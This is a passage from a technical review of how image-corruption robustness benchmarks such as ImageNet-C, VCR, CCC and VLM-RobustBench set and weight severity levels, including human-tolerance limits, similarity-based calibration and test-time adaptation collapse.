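The score runs from 0, for no visible loss, to 1, for a complete loss of visual information. It is the maximum of 0 and the measured loss, so an improvement counts as no loss. The 2022 definition also set the score to 0 whenever the change was too faint for people to see, according to a second measure.

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tests networks over the whole range of visual change. In its frost examples, a barely visible trace scores 0.005 on the visual-change scale, a heavier layer 0.71, and a layer that hides nearly everything 0.96.

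VIF suits corruptions that act locally by weakening the signal or adding noise, including blur, frost and changes in brightness, contrast or colour. It does not suit geometric changes such as elastic transformation. A picture shifted by a few pixels looks the same to a person, but its details no longer line up with the original's. Measures based on neural networks, such as LPIPS, may cover more kinds of change. Shen and colleagues preferred VIF because its limits follow from its formula, whereas those of a trained measure depend on its training data in ways that are hard to predict.

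VIF also does not account for what the picture shows. It counts both blur on a car and blur on the hedge behind it as lost information, though only the blur on the car makes the car harder to recognise.

### Letting people set the limit

Hu and colleagues wanted a requirement that engineers could check before putting a vision system into a car. Their rule is that a change to an image should not affect the system's decision if it does not affect a person's. To apply this rule, they needed to know how much change people tolerate.

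They began with 50 image changes from ImageNet-C and another software library, then removed those that matched no entry in a checklist of computer vision hazards and those that could not vary continuously. They chose eight of the remaining 31, one for each kind of hazard.

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon's crowdsourcing site. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, as in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, and decided whether it contained a car. Each of the eight changes had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The ImageNet part of the experiment produced 80,000 answers.

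The researchers sorted the altered images by visual change, smoothed the results, and used a statistical test to find where people began to do significantly worse. They set one limit for accuracy and another for consistency, which is whether people gave the same answer as they did for the original. Their limits, in visual change:

| Change | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, consistency | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, consistency |
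|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Shift in red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

(For brightness on ImageNet, the paper's text gives slightly different limits, 0.8 and 0.86.)

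People could still spot a car when defocus blur had removed nearly all the visual information, as measured by VIF, but colour jitter began to affect their performance at about half that amount of visual change. Measuring visual change therefore makes corruptions more comparable than level numbers do, but corruptions with equal scores can still differ in difficulty, even for people.

The limits also depend on the experiment. JPEG compression has a limit of 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.60 on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. Deciding between "car" and "not car" is easier than naming one of a thousand classes, so a harder task would probably have lower limits. Because each limit marks the point where a drop becomes statistically significant, collecting more answers could reveal smaller drops and lower the limit.

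A system meets the accuracy requirement if its accuracy on all altered images within the limit *t* is at least as high as on the originals:

$$\mathrm{acc}(f;\ \Delta_v\le t)\ \ge\ \mathrm{acc}(f;\ \text{originals})$$

This requirement is to preserve performance, so a network can meet it without performing well. In the paper's small example, a network passes after classifying a third of the originals and a third of the altered images correctly. The consistency requirement compares the system's answers before and after the change, so engineers can check it without knowing the correct labels.

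Hu and colleagues tested 13 networks, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The evidence of a problem is clearer for the CIFAR-10 networks, whose accuracy fell by as much as 8 points, than for the ImageNet networks. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy under Gaussian noise was only 0.45 points lower than on the originals, with a standard error of 0.61 points. With that much uncertainty, it could have passed only if noise had raised its accuracy by about a point, but its accuracy on the originals was already 99.5%.

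The researchers then compared the human limits with the existing benchmarks. ImageNet-C covers a narrower range than people tolerate for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost, but goes beyond the human limit for brightness. Its images also cluster at certain amounts of visual change, with few at others.

This can change which network looks better. On the frost images in CIFAR-10-C, an adversarially trained network called RLAT was more accurate at recognising cars than a standard network, 98.8% to 97.5%. On images spread across the range of frost that people tolerate, the standard network was ahead, 95.7% to 94.1%. Both tests used the same two networks and the same type of corruption, so the difference comes from how much frost the images contained.

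### Calibrating levels by image similarity

If level numbers are not comparable, a designer can choose the settings so that a given level changes the image by a similar amount across corruptions. 3D Common Corruptions, the more realistic set that RobustBench added to its ImageNet leaderboard in 2022, uses image similarity to calibrate its levels, but it still has five preset strengths per corruption.

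*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) tests classifiers that score an image on a list of named concepts and then choose a class from those scores. It combines four corruptions from ImageNet-C with six new ones that imitate faults such as dead pixels, dust on the lens and lost scan lines. The new corruptions had no established severity levels, so the researchers set them by comparing 500 clean images with their corrupted versions. They aimed for a PSNR near 25 decibels and a high SSIM at level 1, and for a PSNR of 12 to 14 decibels and an SSIM of 0.30 to 0.40 at level 5.

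Some corruptions could not meet both the PSNR and SSIM targets, because each new corruption has only one setting, such as the share of the image to cover, and changing it affects both measures. Covering 30% of the image with a solid patch gives a PSNR of 11.8 decibels, close to the target, but an SSIM of 0.67, because the rest of the image is untouched. Salt-and-pepper noise at a similar PSNR has an SSIM of only 0.14.

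The researchers used the ImageNet-C corruptions unchanged, and these are further from the targets. JPEG compression at level 5 has a PSNR of 24.7 decibels, which is about the target for level 1.

Even where the similarity figures are close, the difficulty is not. The table gives level 5 results on ImageNet for DCBM, one of the three classifiers, which is 70% accurate on clean images:

| Corruption at level 5 | PSNR (decibels) | SSIM | Accuracy (%) |
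|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 24.7 | 0.71 | 24 |
| Motion blur | 18.0 | 0.47 | 14 |
| Gaussian noise | 13.4 | 0.17 | 5 |
| Fog | 12.2 | 0.47 | 28 |
| Regular grid of missing pixels | 12.2 | 0.28 | 38 |
| Solid patch | 11.8 | 0.67 | 47 |

By both measures, JPEG compression changes the image less than the solid patch does, yet the classifier is only half as accurate on the compressed images. The averages for the whole set at level 5 show the same pattern. The six new corruptions have a lower PSNR than the four from ImageNet-C (12 decibels against 17), but the classifier is more accurate on them (33% against 18%). A patch destroys part of the image and leaves the rest for the classifier to use, while blur and compression damage fine detail everywhere.

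These results support the researchers' warning about comparing levels across corruptions, but their calibration was still useful. It made each new corruption steadily stronger from one level to the next without using any classifier's errors, so the levels do not favour a particular network.

A target such as "SSIM of 0.35" means little without the exact method of calculation. The concept-bottleneck study and Becker and colleagues both report SSIM for ImageNet-C-style noise and fog, but they disagree about which is worse. At level 1, Becker and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.99 for Gaussian noise and 0.84 for fog, so noise looks almost harmless. The concept-bottleneck study reports 0.58 and 0.64, so noise looks slightly worse than fog. The two studies used different photographs, but their PSNR figures for these corruptions are within 3 decibels of each other, so the most likely explanation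 is that they calculated SSIM differently.

### Calibrating levels by a classifier's errors

Benchmark designers can calibrate difficulty directly by strengthening each corruption until a chosen reference network reaches a chosen error rate. CCC, a benchmark of gradually changing corruptions, was calibrated with a reference network. Mintun and colleagues used a looser version for ImageNet-C-bar, requiring a standard network's average error to be within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C. This matches the average difficulty of the two sets of corruptions, but not the difficulty of their individual levels.

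The mCE instead divides by AlexNet's errors, which adjusts the score after the test and leaves the images unchanged. If level 3 is mild for one corruption but destroys most of the picture for another, the division doesn't make the two tests equally hard.

Setting levels by a reference network makes them equally hard for that network, but not necessarily for others. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) provides an example, though from vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, and not from image classifiers. At the highest level, shot noise lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 by 12.9 points and pixelation by 11.4. The Molmo 2 models lost more to pixelation, with an average drop of 8.3 points compared with 5.6 for shot noise. Matching the two corruptions on Gemma 3 would mean weakening the noise slightly, which would widen the gap between them for Molmo 2.

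Calibration against a reference network can also become outdated. If later networks are trained to cope with noise, noise levels matched to an older network become easy for them while other corruptions stay hard. Calibration by image similarity avoids this problem because the similarity between two stored images never changes.

### When a milder corruption does more harm

A higher severity level should at least be harder than a lower one, whatever the distance between them. *VLM-RobustBench* tested this with 42 corruptions at three levels of its own (low, middle and high). It evaluated nine models on two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMBench, where the answers depend heavily on the picture, and MMMU-Pro, whose harder questions rely more on reasoning.

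For each model and corruption, they checked whether accuracy fell further at each higher level. They counted a violation if the low level did more harm than the middle one, or the middle one more than the high one. Violations occurred in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. (Their main text excludes ties from the count, while the caption to the results implies that ties are included.)

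For comparison with these rates, putting the three levels in random order, with no ties, would produce violations 83% of the time, because five of the six possible orders are violations. Many of the differences are also tiny. On MMBench, 304 of the 378 combinations of model and corruption lowered accuracy by no more than one point at the low level. With 869 questions, a single answer is worth 0.12 points, so one or two answers can reverse the order. The researchers argue that because each corrupted image is fixed, the violations are not due to chance. But where the gaps are this small, another sample of questions could still give a different order.

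Chance probably matters more on MMMU-Pro, which has only 532 questions in the test. Removing the pictures lowers the models' scores there by an average of 11.9 points, compared with 46.7 on MMBench, so the effect of damaging the pictures is harder to see.

Overall, harm rose with the severity level. On MMBench, accuracy fell by more than 3 points in 26 of the 378 cases at the low level, 69 at the middle level and 171 at the high level.

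Glass blur is an exception, because it did less damage as the severity level rose. At the low level it lowered the nine models' MMBench scores by an average of 8.1 points, more than most other corruptions did at the high level. The Qwen3-VL models lost 7.0 points at the low level, 5.6 at the middle level and 4.1 at the high level, and the InternVL3.5 models lost 9.8, 8.3 and 7.1. This reversal is unlikely to be chance, since it appears in both model families. The only setting listed for glass blur is the width of the blur, which grows from 0.5 to 1.3. A wider blur may smooth over the scrambled pixels and make them less confusing, but the researchers did not test this.

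Comparisons between corruptions are even less reliable. High-severity JPEG compression (quality 20 out of 100) lowered the Qwen3-VL models' scores by only 0.3 points, far less than low-severity glass blur did.

For image classifiers, the order of the levels may be more dependable. In the concept-bottleneck study, DCBM's accuracy on ImageNet fell at every step from level 1 to level 5 for all ten corruptions. But those ten did not include glass blur, frost, elastic transformation or saturation, the four corruptions whose ImageNet-C levels are out of order in Becker and colleagues' PSNR measurements.

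## Testing over the whole visible range (2024)

The same severity level can mean very different amounts of damage, and ImageNet-C's images cluster at certain amounts of visual change. To address both problems, Shen and colleagues dropped the levels and averaged a classifier's results over the whole range of visual change, from an untouched image to one with no visual information left. Under Gaussian noise, some of the 21 networks they tested ranked differently on this score than on ImageNet-C's. The study is the most direct evidence that fixed levels can hide differences in robustness. It does not show how much of the effect comes from the levels and how much from the weight each score gives to mild and heavy corruption.

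### The average over all amounts of visual change

Their measure is called visually-continuous corruption robustness (VCR). It uses the visual-change score *v* that Hu and colleagues had based on Visual Information Fidelity. Write γ for whatever the classifier is supposed to do when an image *x* becomes a corrupted image *x*′. Then

$$\mathcal{R}_{\gamma}=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,1)}\big[P(\gamma\mid v)\big]$$

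The inner part is the share of images with visual change *v* that the classifier handles correctly. The outer part averages these shares, weighting every value of *v* equally. VCR is the area under the curve when the share is plotted against visual change.

Shen and colleagues use two versions. For accuracy, the classifier should give the correct label *y*:

$$\mathcal{R}_{a}=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,1)}\big[P(f(x')=y\mid v)\big]$$

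For consistency, it should give the same answer as it did before the corruption:

$$\mathcal{R}_{p}=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,1)}\big[P(f(x')=f(x)\mid v)\big]$$

The two versions can rank networks differently. Under Gaussian noise, the vision transformer DeiT-B had a higher accuracy score than an adversarially trained ConvNeXt network but a lower consistency score. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that DeiT-B is less stable, which is a fair reading, but repeating a mistake also raises a network's consistency, just as it improves its flip rate on ImageNet-P. Suppose one classifier gets 70 of 100 corrupted images right, all of which it also got right when clean, and changes its answer on the other 30. Its accuracy and consistency are both 70%. Another classifier gets 66 right, all of which it also got right when clean, repeats its earlier wrong answer on 10, and changes its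 answer on the other 24. Its consistency is 76%, although its accuracy is only 66%.

### How the estimate works

Nobody can test a classifier at every value of *v*, so Shen and colleagues estimate the curve from a sample. For each corruption, they:

1. draw a photograph at random, and a corruption parameter at random from its full range, with every value equally likely;
2. corrupt the photograph and measure the visual change;
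3. place the result in one of about 40 narrow bins according to its visual change;
4. repeat this 50,000 times, then work out the share of correct (or consistent) answers in every bin that holds at least 20 images;
5. fit a smooth curve through these shares, with the condition that it can never rise;
6. take the area under the curve from 0 to 1.

They fix the start of the curve because the result at zero visual change is already known. Accuracy there equals the classifier's accuracy on clean images, and consistency equals 1.

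Sorting images into bins by corruption strength keeps the number of images at each strength from affecting the score. For example, suppose a classifier gets 80% of 100 mildly corrupted images right and 30% of 900 heavily corrupted ones. Its plain average accuracy is 35%, because most of the images are heavily corrupted, while the average of the two rates is 55%. ImageNet-C scores are plain averages over images, so they depend on how many images fall at each strength.

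Shen and colleagues choose the parameter at random, rather than the visual change, because they only know the visual change after corrupting the image. To spread the images more evenly, a program could learn how visual change depends on the parameter, work backwards from evenly spaced visual changes to the parameters that produce them, and repeat until the bins are full. They outline this method but judge that it would take too much computation.

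The method also requires that the curve never rise, which smooths away chance bumps but would hide a real case in which more visual change did less harm. The bins don't all contain the same photographs. Brightening a dim photograph may never destroy much of its detail, so the high bins for brightness will hold mostly pictures that were already bright. If those pictures are easier or harder to classify for some other reason, the curve will partly reflect that difference.

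### How much of the range ImageNet-C covers

Shen and colleagues compared their images with ImageNet-C's on nine shared corruptions. Eight are among the benchmark's main fifteen, and Gaussian blur is one of the four extras. The comparison omits seven of the main corruptions, including fog, contrast and JPEG compression. Shen and colleagues counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. The bin counts in the table are calculated from their published percentages.

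| Corruption | ImageNet-C, coverage (%) | ImageNet-C, bins | New set, coverage (%) | New set, bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0 | 23 | 100.0 | 39 |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4 | 22 | 97.4 | 38 |
| Defocus blur | 53.8 | 21 | 92.3 | 36 |
| Shot noise | 46.2 | 18 | 59.0 | 23 |
| Frost | 43.6 | 17 | 100.0 | 39 |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6 | 17 | 87.2 | 34 |
| Impulse noise | 38.5 | 15 | 64.1 | 25 |
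| Motion blur | 33.3 | 13 | 97.4 | 38 |
| Glass blur | 33.3 | 13 | 94.9 | 37 |

On average, ImageNet-C covers 45% of the range and the new sets cover 88%, even though ImageNet-C has 250,000 images for each corruption and each new set has only 50,000.

The paper describes 40 bins, but every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/39. For example, 59.0% is 23/39, while the nearest multiples of 1/40 are 57.5% and 60.0%. This is because the published algorithm multiplies the visual change by 39 and rounds down, which puts every value below 1 into one of 39 bins. Only a visual change of exactly 1 could reach the 40th bin. The mistake makes little difference, since dividing by 40 would lower each figure by at most 2.5 percentage points.

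Coverage is a crude measure, because a bin with 20 images counts as much as a bin with 20,000, but it helps show where ImageNet-C lacks images. None of its defocus-blur images have a visual change below 0.2 or above 0.8, and it covers 21 of the about 23 bins between those values. For Gaussian noise, it has almost no images below 0.5. If all 17 of its covered bins are above 0.5, they fill all but two or three of the bins in that range.

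ImageNet-C has few gaps between its levels, at least for these two corruptions. Its five settings produce an almost continuous spread because the same setting changes different photographs by different amounts. However, it lacks the ends of the range, which for Gaussian noise mostly means the mild end.

The new sets also contain few lightly corrupted images for shot and impulse noise. Shen and colleagues explain that both kinds of noise grow exponentially with their parameters, so sampling those parameters uniformly produces few mild corruptions. For shot noise, the new set covers only five more bins than ImageNet-C.

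The fitted curve starts from clean accuracy and fills in the missing bins, which Shen and colleagues say limits their effect on the score. How well this works depends on how far accuracy falls before the first measured bin. Suppose the 16 missing shot-noise bins are all at the mild end, covering 41% of the range, and that accuracy is 76% on clean images and 60% in the first measured bin. Since the curve cannot rise, the true accuracy in between is from 60% to 76%. This stretch then contributes between 0.25 and 0.31 to VCR, and a curve through the middle could be wrong by about 0.03. That error is acceptable for comparing a weak network with a strong one but too large for separating two similar ones.

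### Rankings that change under Gaussian noise

Shen and colleagues point out two changes in ranking among networks tested on Gaussian noise. One involves two ResNet-50s from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which were trained on pictures repainted in the styles of paintings. SIN learned only from the repainted pictures, while SIN_IN_IN learned from repainted and ordinary pictures together and was then trained further on ordinary ones. SIN is more accurate on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but SIN_IN_IN has the higher VCR.

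The earlier results for these two networks suggest why. For the last three rows, lower is better.

| | SIN | SIN_IN_IN |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images (%) | 60.2 | 76.7 |
| Corruption error, Gaussian noise (%) | 71.2 | 75.9 |
| Corruption error, brightness (%) | 79.0 | 55.7 |
| Mean corruption error, all 15 corruptions (%) | 77.3 | 73.8 |

SIN_IN_IN is 16.5 percentage points more accurate on clean images, so it must also be ahead when the noise is very light. ImageNet-C contains almost none of these lightly corrupted images, while VCR gives them half of the weight. A rough calculation shows that this could be enough to reverse the order. AlexNet's error cannot exceed 100%, so the gap of 4.7 between the two corruption errors for Gaussian noise corresponds to at most 4.7 percentage points of accuracy. If SIN_IN_IN's lead shrinks steadily from 16.5 points at zero visual change to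 nothing at 0.5, and it trails by 4.7 points from there to 1, it gains 16.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2, or 4.1 points, over the lower half and loses 4.7 × 0.5, or 2.4 points, over the upper half. It then finishes 1.8 points ahead overall. The real gap in clean accuracy may have been smaller in the VCR test, because Shen and colleagues grouped the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, so mistaking one class for a similar one often no longer counted as an error.

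This reversal is a real limitation of the Gaussian-noise score when it is used alone. Someone choosing a network for a camera with slight sensor noise would do better with SIN_IN_IN, but SIN has the better Gaussian-noise score. Readers could already see this problem from the clean accuracy, which papers routinely report. The full benchmark also ranks SIN_IN_IN higher. Its mean corruption error is lower, and on the RobustBench leaderboard, as reproduced on PyPI, it averages 42.0% accuracy over all the corruptions, against 39.9% for SIN.

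The other pair consists of two ResNet-50s trained with *NoisyMix*, which adds noise to both the training images and the values inside the network. The two versions, NoisyMix and NoisyMix_new, are almost equally accurate on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but NoisyMix_new has the higher VCR. Clean accuracy cannot explain this, since the leaderboard lists 77.0% for the older version and 76.9% for the newer one. The difference must come from how the two models handle light noise, or from the different weights the two scores give to heavier noise.

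That makes the NoisyMix pair the better example of a difference that fixed levels hide, but also a much less certain one. Shen and colleagues show the scores in a bar chart without error bars. If the 50,000 images were spread evenly over the range and accuracy were near 50%, sampling error would give a margin of only about 0.4 points. But a bin with only 20 images has a margin of error of about 22 points, so thinly filled bins can make the total much less precise. Retraining the same network with different random seeds would add further variation, and the test includes only one trained copy of each version. NoisyMix_new is also slightly ahead on the leaderboard's average over all corruptions, 53.3% to 52.5%, so it may be a little more robust in general.

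Two pairs are also weak evidence of how often rankings change. A rank correlation between the two scores across all 21 networks would measure this. If it were close to 1, ImageNet-C would be a good substitute for VCR in most comparisons, despite the results for these four networks.

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) also varied the strength of image changes continuously in *CNS-Bench*, and found that accuracy losses and rankings can both differ with the type and scale of the change. This supports the general point that rankings depend on strength, but it does not replicate the VCR experiment, because CNS-Bench uses its own images and measures strength differently.

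### Gaps, missing ends and weights

An invented example helps separate the possible causes of a reversal. Suppose classifier A's accuracy at visual change *v* is 0.90 − 0.80*v*, and classifier B's is 0.70 − 0.45*v*. A is better on clean images but loses accuracy faster. A benchmark tests both at five levels, which happen to produce visual changes of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

| Visual change | A | B |
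|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0.900 | 0.700 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.475 |
| 0.6 | 0.420 | 0.430 |
| 0.7 | 0.340 | 0.385 |
| 0.8 | 0.260 | 0.340 |
| 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.295 |
| Average of the five levels | 0.340 | 0.385 |
| Average over the whole range (VCR) | 0.500 | 0.475 |

B scores higher on the five levels, but A scores higher on VCR. The ranking changes because the five levels only cover visual changes from 0.5 to 0.9, not because of their number or the gaps between them. Testing every visual change in that range would still give averages of 0.340 for A and 0.385 for B, because accuracy falls in a straight line. Five levels at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would give 0.500 for A and 0.475 for B, exactly the same as VCR.

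Real accuracy curves are usually s-shaped, but five well-placed levels can still give a good average. Take a classifier whose accuracy is

$$0.05+\frac{0.80}{1+e^{15(v-0.65)}}$$

Accuracy falls from about 85% to about 5%, with most of the drop between visual changes of 0.5 and 0.8. The area under the curve is 0.570, and the average accuracy at the five evenly spaced levels is 0.569. For any curve that only falls, the error of this average is at most a tenth of the total drop, or 0.08 for a drop from 85% to 5%. The error could reach that limit only if the classifier failed on nearly all the images at almost the same visual change. The classifier does fail abruptly on a single image, but it fails at different points for different images, so its accuracy over thousands of them falls more smoothly.

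Shen and colleagues conclude that testing with "a fixed and pre-selected number of parameter values" can miss robustness problems. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that an average score depends much less on the number of settings than on where they lie, and that ImageNet-C's settings leave out the ends of the range. Gaps between settings matter more for finding exactly where a classifier begins to fail.

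The missing end of the range results partly from missing images and partly from how researchers calculate the score. In the example, a researcher who knew the visual change at each of the five levels could draw a line from the clean accuracy through the five results and extend it to *v* = 1. The area under it would be 0.500 for A and 0.475 for B, without any new images. Shen and colleagues could have done the same with real data by fitting their curve to the ImageNet-C images, sorted by visual change. Whether this reproduced the VCR rankings would have shown whether the fault lay mainly in the plain average or in the missing images. Their comparison changes both the images and the averaging method, so it cannot separate the two effects.

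A single VCR score can also hide the point where two networks' accuracy curves cross. Under uniform noise, which is not in ImageNet-C, DeiT-B is more accurate than the smaller DeiT-S up to a visual change of about 0.8, but beyond that its accuracy drops rapidly and falls far below that of DeiT-S. The curves show this, but the total area under each one does not. Someone who expects very heavy noise therefore needs the curves, just as a user of ImageNet-C needs the five separate results.

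### Is equal weight any less arbitrary?

In the invented example, average accuracy depends only on the average visual change of the test images, because both lines are straight. Classifier A has the higher average accuracy if that change is below 0.57, and B does if it is above. The five levels average 0.7, so B scores higher on them, while VCR averages 0.5, so A scores higher there. Which classifier is better for a real camera depends on the pictures that camera takes, which neither score reflects.

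The meaning of equal weight also depends on the scale. Suppose another researcher measures damage by the square of *v*, which also runs from 0 to 1 and puts the images in the same order. Giving every value on this scale equal weight raises the average *v* from one half to two thirds, and B now wins by 0.400 to 0.367. The two researchers reach opposite conclusions about the same classifiers even though both cover the full range.

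For Gaussian noise, the choice of scale strongly affects how much light noise counts toward a score. ImageNet-C's mildest noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.08 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and almost none of its images have a visual change below 0.5. So nearly all images in the lower half of the visual-change range must have σ below 0.08. VCR gives these images half of the total weight. A score that weighted every σ equally from 0 to ImageNet-C's maximum of 0.38 would give them about a fifth at most, and ImageNet-C gives them almost none. Visual change rises quickly with the first noise added, so a score based on it gives light noise a lot of weight.

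Other reasonable scales, such as PSNR and SSIM, would give different weights. Equal visual change also does not mean equal difficulty, as Hu and colleagues' limits for people showed.

The weights could be based on how often each kind of damage occurs, which is the principle behind the original definition in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness* (2019). That definition implies neither five equal levels nor equal weight over visual change. Most photographs are probably only lightly damaged, which would favour VCR's attention to the mild end. A system for use in snowstorms would need more emphasis on the severe end. In a footnote, Shen and colleagues suggest giving more weight to heavy snow for networks used in the Arctic.

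VCR gives images with a visual change from 0.9 to 1 as much weight as those from 0 to 0.1, although some of the most heavily changed images show almost nothing. *SwordBench* excludes ImageNet-C's level 5 for a similar reason, even though CLIP, the model it tests, loses the most accuracy there. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* keeps its harshest level but sets it so that classifiers stay above chance, because a test cannot show which part of a model failed if every classifier is guessing. In VCR, images on which every network is guessing add about the same amount to every score, which leaves the order unchanged but makes the differences look smaller.

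The mild end of the range may add little for some strong models. In *SwordBench*, CLIP's accuracy does not visibly drop until level 3 under Gaussian noise and level 4 under shot noise. For such a model, the mild half of the VCR curve would largely repeat its clean accuracy. That helps predict overall accuracy across all conditions but is less useful for measuring robustness separately from general ability, which is the reason Hendrycks and Dietterich added the relative score.

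Weighting all levels of visual change equally is still an improvement in some ways. The rule is explicit and the same for every corruption, whereas ImageNet-C's weights come from lists of settings that nobody has explained. Readers who disagree with the rule can apply other weights to the same curve. They cannot do this for light Gaussian noise with ImageNet-C, because it has hardly any such images to reweight. Testing the whole range can also use a fixed set of files, and a set of 50,000 images per corruption is only a fifth as large as ImageNet-C's.

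### Retraining on the new images

Shen and colleagues also tested whether their images could make networks more robust. They took about 12,000 photographs from ImageNet's training set, corrupted them over the full range, and used them to fine-tune a standard ResNet-50 and SIN. They adjusted all of each network's parameters and note that five passes through the images are usually enough to show some progress. They report results for three corruptions:

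| Network and corruption | Accuracy VCR, before | Accuracy VCR, after | Consistency VCR, before | Consistency VCR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, glass blur | 0.468 | 0.647 | 0.502 | 0.744 |
| ResNet-50, median blur | 0.532 | 0.694 | 0.573 | 0.728 |
| ResNet-50, frost | 0.429 | 0.575 | 0.473 | 0.678 |
| SIN, glass blur | 0.334 | 0.572 | 0.397 | 0.684 |
| SIN, median blur | 0.522 | 0.650 | 0.605 | 0.729 |
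| SIN, frost | 0.423 | 0.517 | 0.513 | 0.647 |

The gains are large for so little training. Accuracy on glass blur improved the most in both networks, by 18 points for ResNet-50 and 24 for SIN. Glass blur is also one of the two corruptions for which ImageNet-C covers the least of the visible range.

Shen and colleagues argue that retraining worked because the networks had not seen this distribution of corruption before, even though they were "already optimized" for the corruptions in ImageNet-C. They take this as evidence of a weakness that tests at preset levels cannot detect. But neither network had trained on glass blur or frost at any strength. The standard ResNet-50 was trained on ordinary photographs, and SIN on repainted ones. A simpler explanation is that networks improve on a corruption when they train on it, which researchers had known since the early studies of blur and noise.

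The choice of corruptions does not support the argument either. ResNet-50 gained 16 points on median blur, which is not in ImageNet-C, compared with 15 on frost, which the benchmark includes. The benchmark's incomplete coverage therefore cannot explain the gain on median blur.

A control group would make the test much more informative. One copy of each network could train on photographs corrupted at ImageNet-C's five levels, and another on the same photographs corrupted over the full range. If both reached about 0.65 on glass blur, five levels would have been enough for training. If the five-level copy improved at those levels but still failed on very mild or very heavy blur, that would be good evidence that fixed levels leave a weakness developers would not notice.

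The results also do not cover corruptions outside the retraining set, and gains from retraining can fail to transfer to them, as Geirhos and colleagues had found in their comparison with people. Covering the whole range of one corruption does not solve this, because it adds only new strengths of the same kind of damage.

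## Gradual corruptions and the point of failure (2020–2026)

VCR covers the whole range of corruption strengths but still averages the results. Other researchers vary the strength to track how a model performs as conditions gradually change, or to find the strength at which it first makes a mistake. A few prove that a model makes no mistakes anywhere in a range of strengths. Several of these tests still use preset strengths.

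### Corruptions that drift into one another

*CCC* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) introduced Continuously Changing Corruptions, a benchmark for test-time adaptation in which one ImageNet-C corruption slowly fades out as another fades in. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) gave the full design and results. Researchers in test-time adaptation mostly tested at severity level 5 and restored the original model before each new corruption, so their results did not show how a method would perform after running for a long time.

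In CCC, every image receives two corruptions, one after the other. The strength of each runs from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, which gives 20 nonzero strengths, three of them milder than level 1. Press and colleagues interpolated between ImageNet-C's settings to get these strengths. For example, Gaussian noise at level 3.5 falls between the original σ values of 0.18 and 0.26.

The calibration measured how hard each combination is by running a standard ResNet-50 on 5,000 images for every ordered pair of corruptions at every pair of strengths. Fifteen corruptions make 210 ordered pairs, and 21 strengths each (counting zero) make 441 combinations per pair, so this required 463 million corrupted images.

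A program then computes a route from one corruption to the next. Each step either weakens the old corruption or strengthens the new one by 0.25, and the program picks the route on which ResNet-50's average accuracy comes closest to a target. The targets are 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard. A transition takes about 23 stages on CCC-Easy and 34 on CCC-Medium. On CCC-Hard it always takes 41, the maximum, because the route runs from one corruption at full strength to the other at full strength. Each stage lasts 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images, and a complete run has 7.5 million.

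The calibration matters because without it, a fall in accuracy could mean either that the method was getting worse or that the images were getting harder. However, the difficulty labels apply only to ResNet-50. Without adaptation, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 classifies 42.0% of CCC-Medium images correctly, compared with 17.3% for ResNet-50. ViT-B/16's accuracy also stays steady along the stream, as a comparison over time requires.

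### Adaptation methods that collapse

Many adaptation methods build on one called Tent, which uses the entropy of a network's output. If the network gives class *k* the probability $p_k$, the entropy is

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

The entropy of a network's prediction is low when almost all the probability is on one class. After each batch of images, Tent slightly adjusts some of the network's internal scales and offsets to lower the entropy, without needing labels. At first, greater confidence often goes with greater accuracy. But a network can also lower its entropy by becoming confident in wrong answers, and in the extreme case it assigns every image to the same few classes. Press and colleagues say that a model has "collapsed" when its accuracy falls below that of the same network without adaptation.

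They compared CCC with an existing stream that joins ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions end to end at level 5, 750,000 images in all. Some of their results for ResNet-50, in per cent accuracy:

| Method | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Batch statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
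| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

The method in the second row re-estimates the averages that the network uses to rescale its internal values. It does this separately for each batch and carries nothing over from one batch to the next. CoTTA restores a random 0.1% of the weights after every step. ETA learns only from confident predictions that differ from earlier ones, and EATA adds a penalty for moving far from the original weights.

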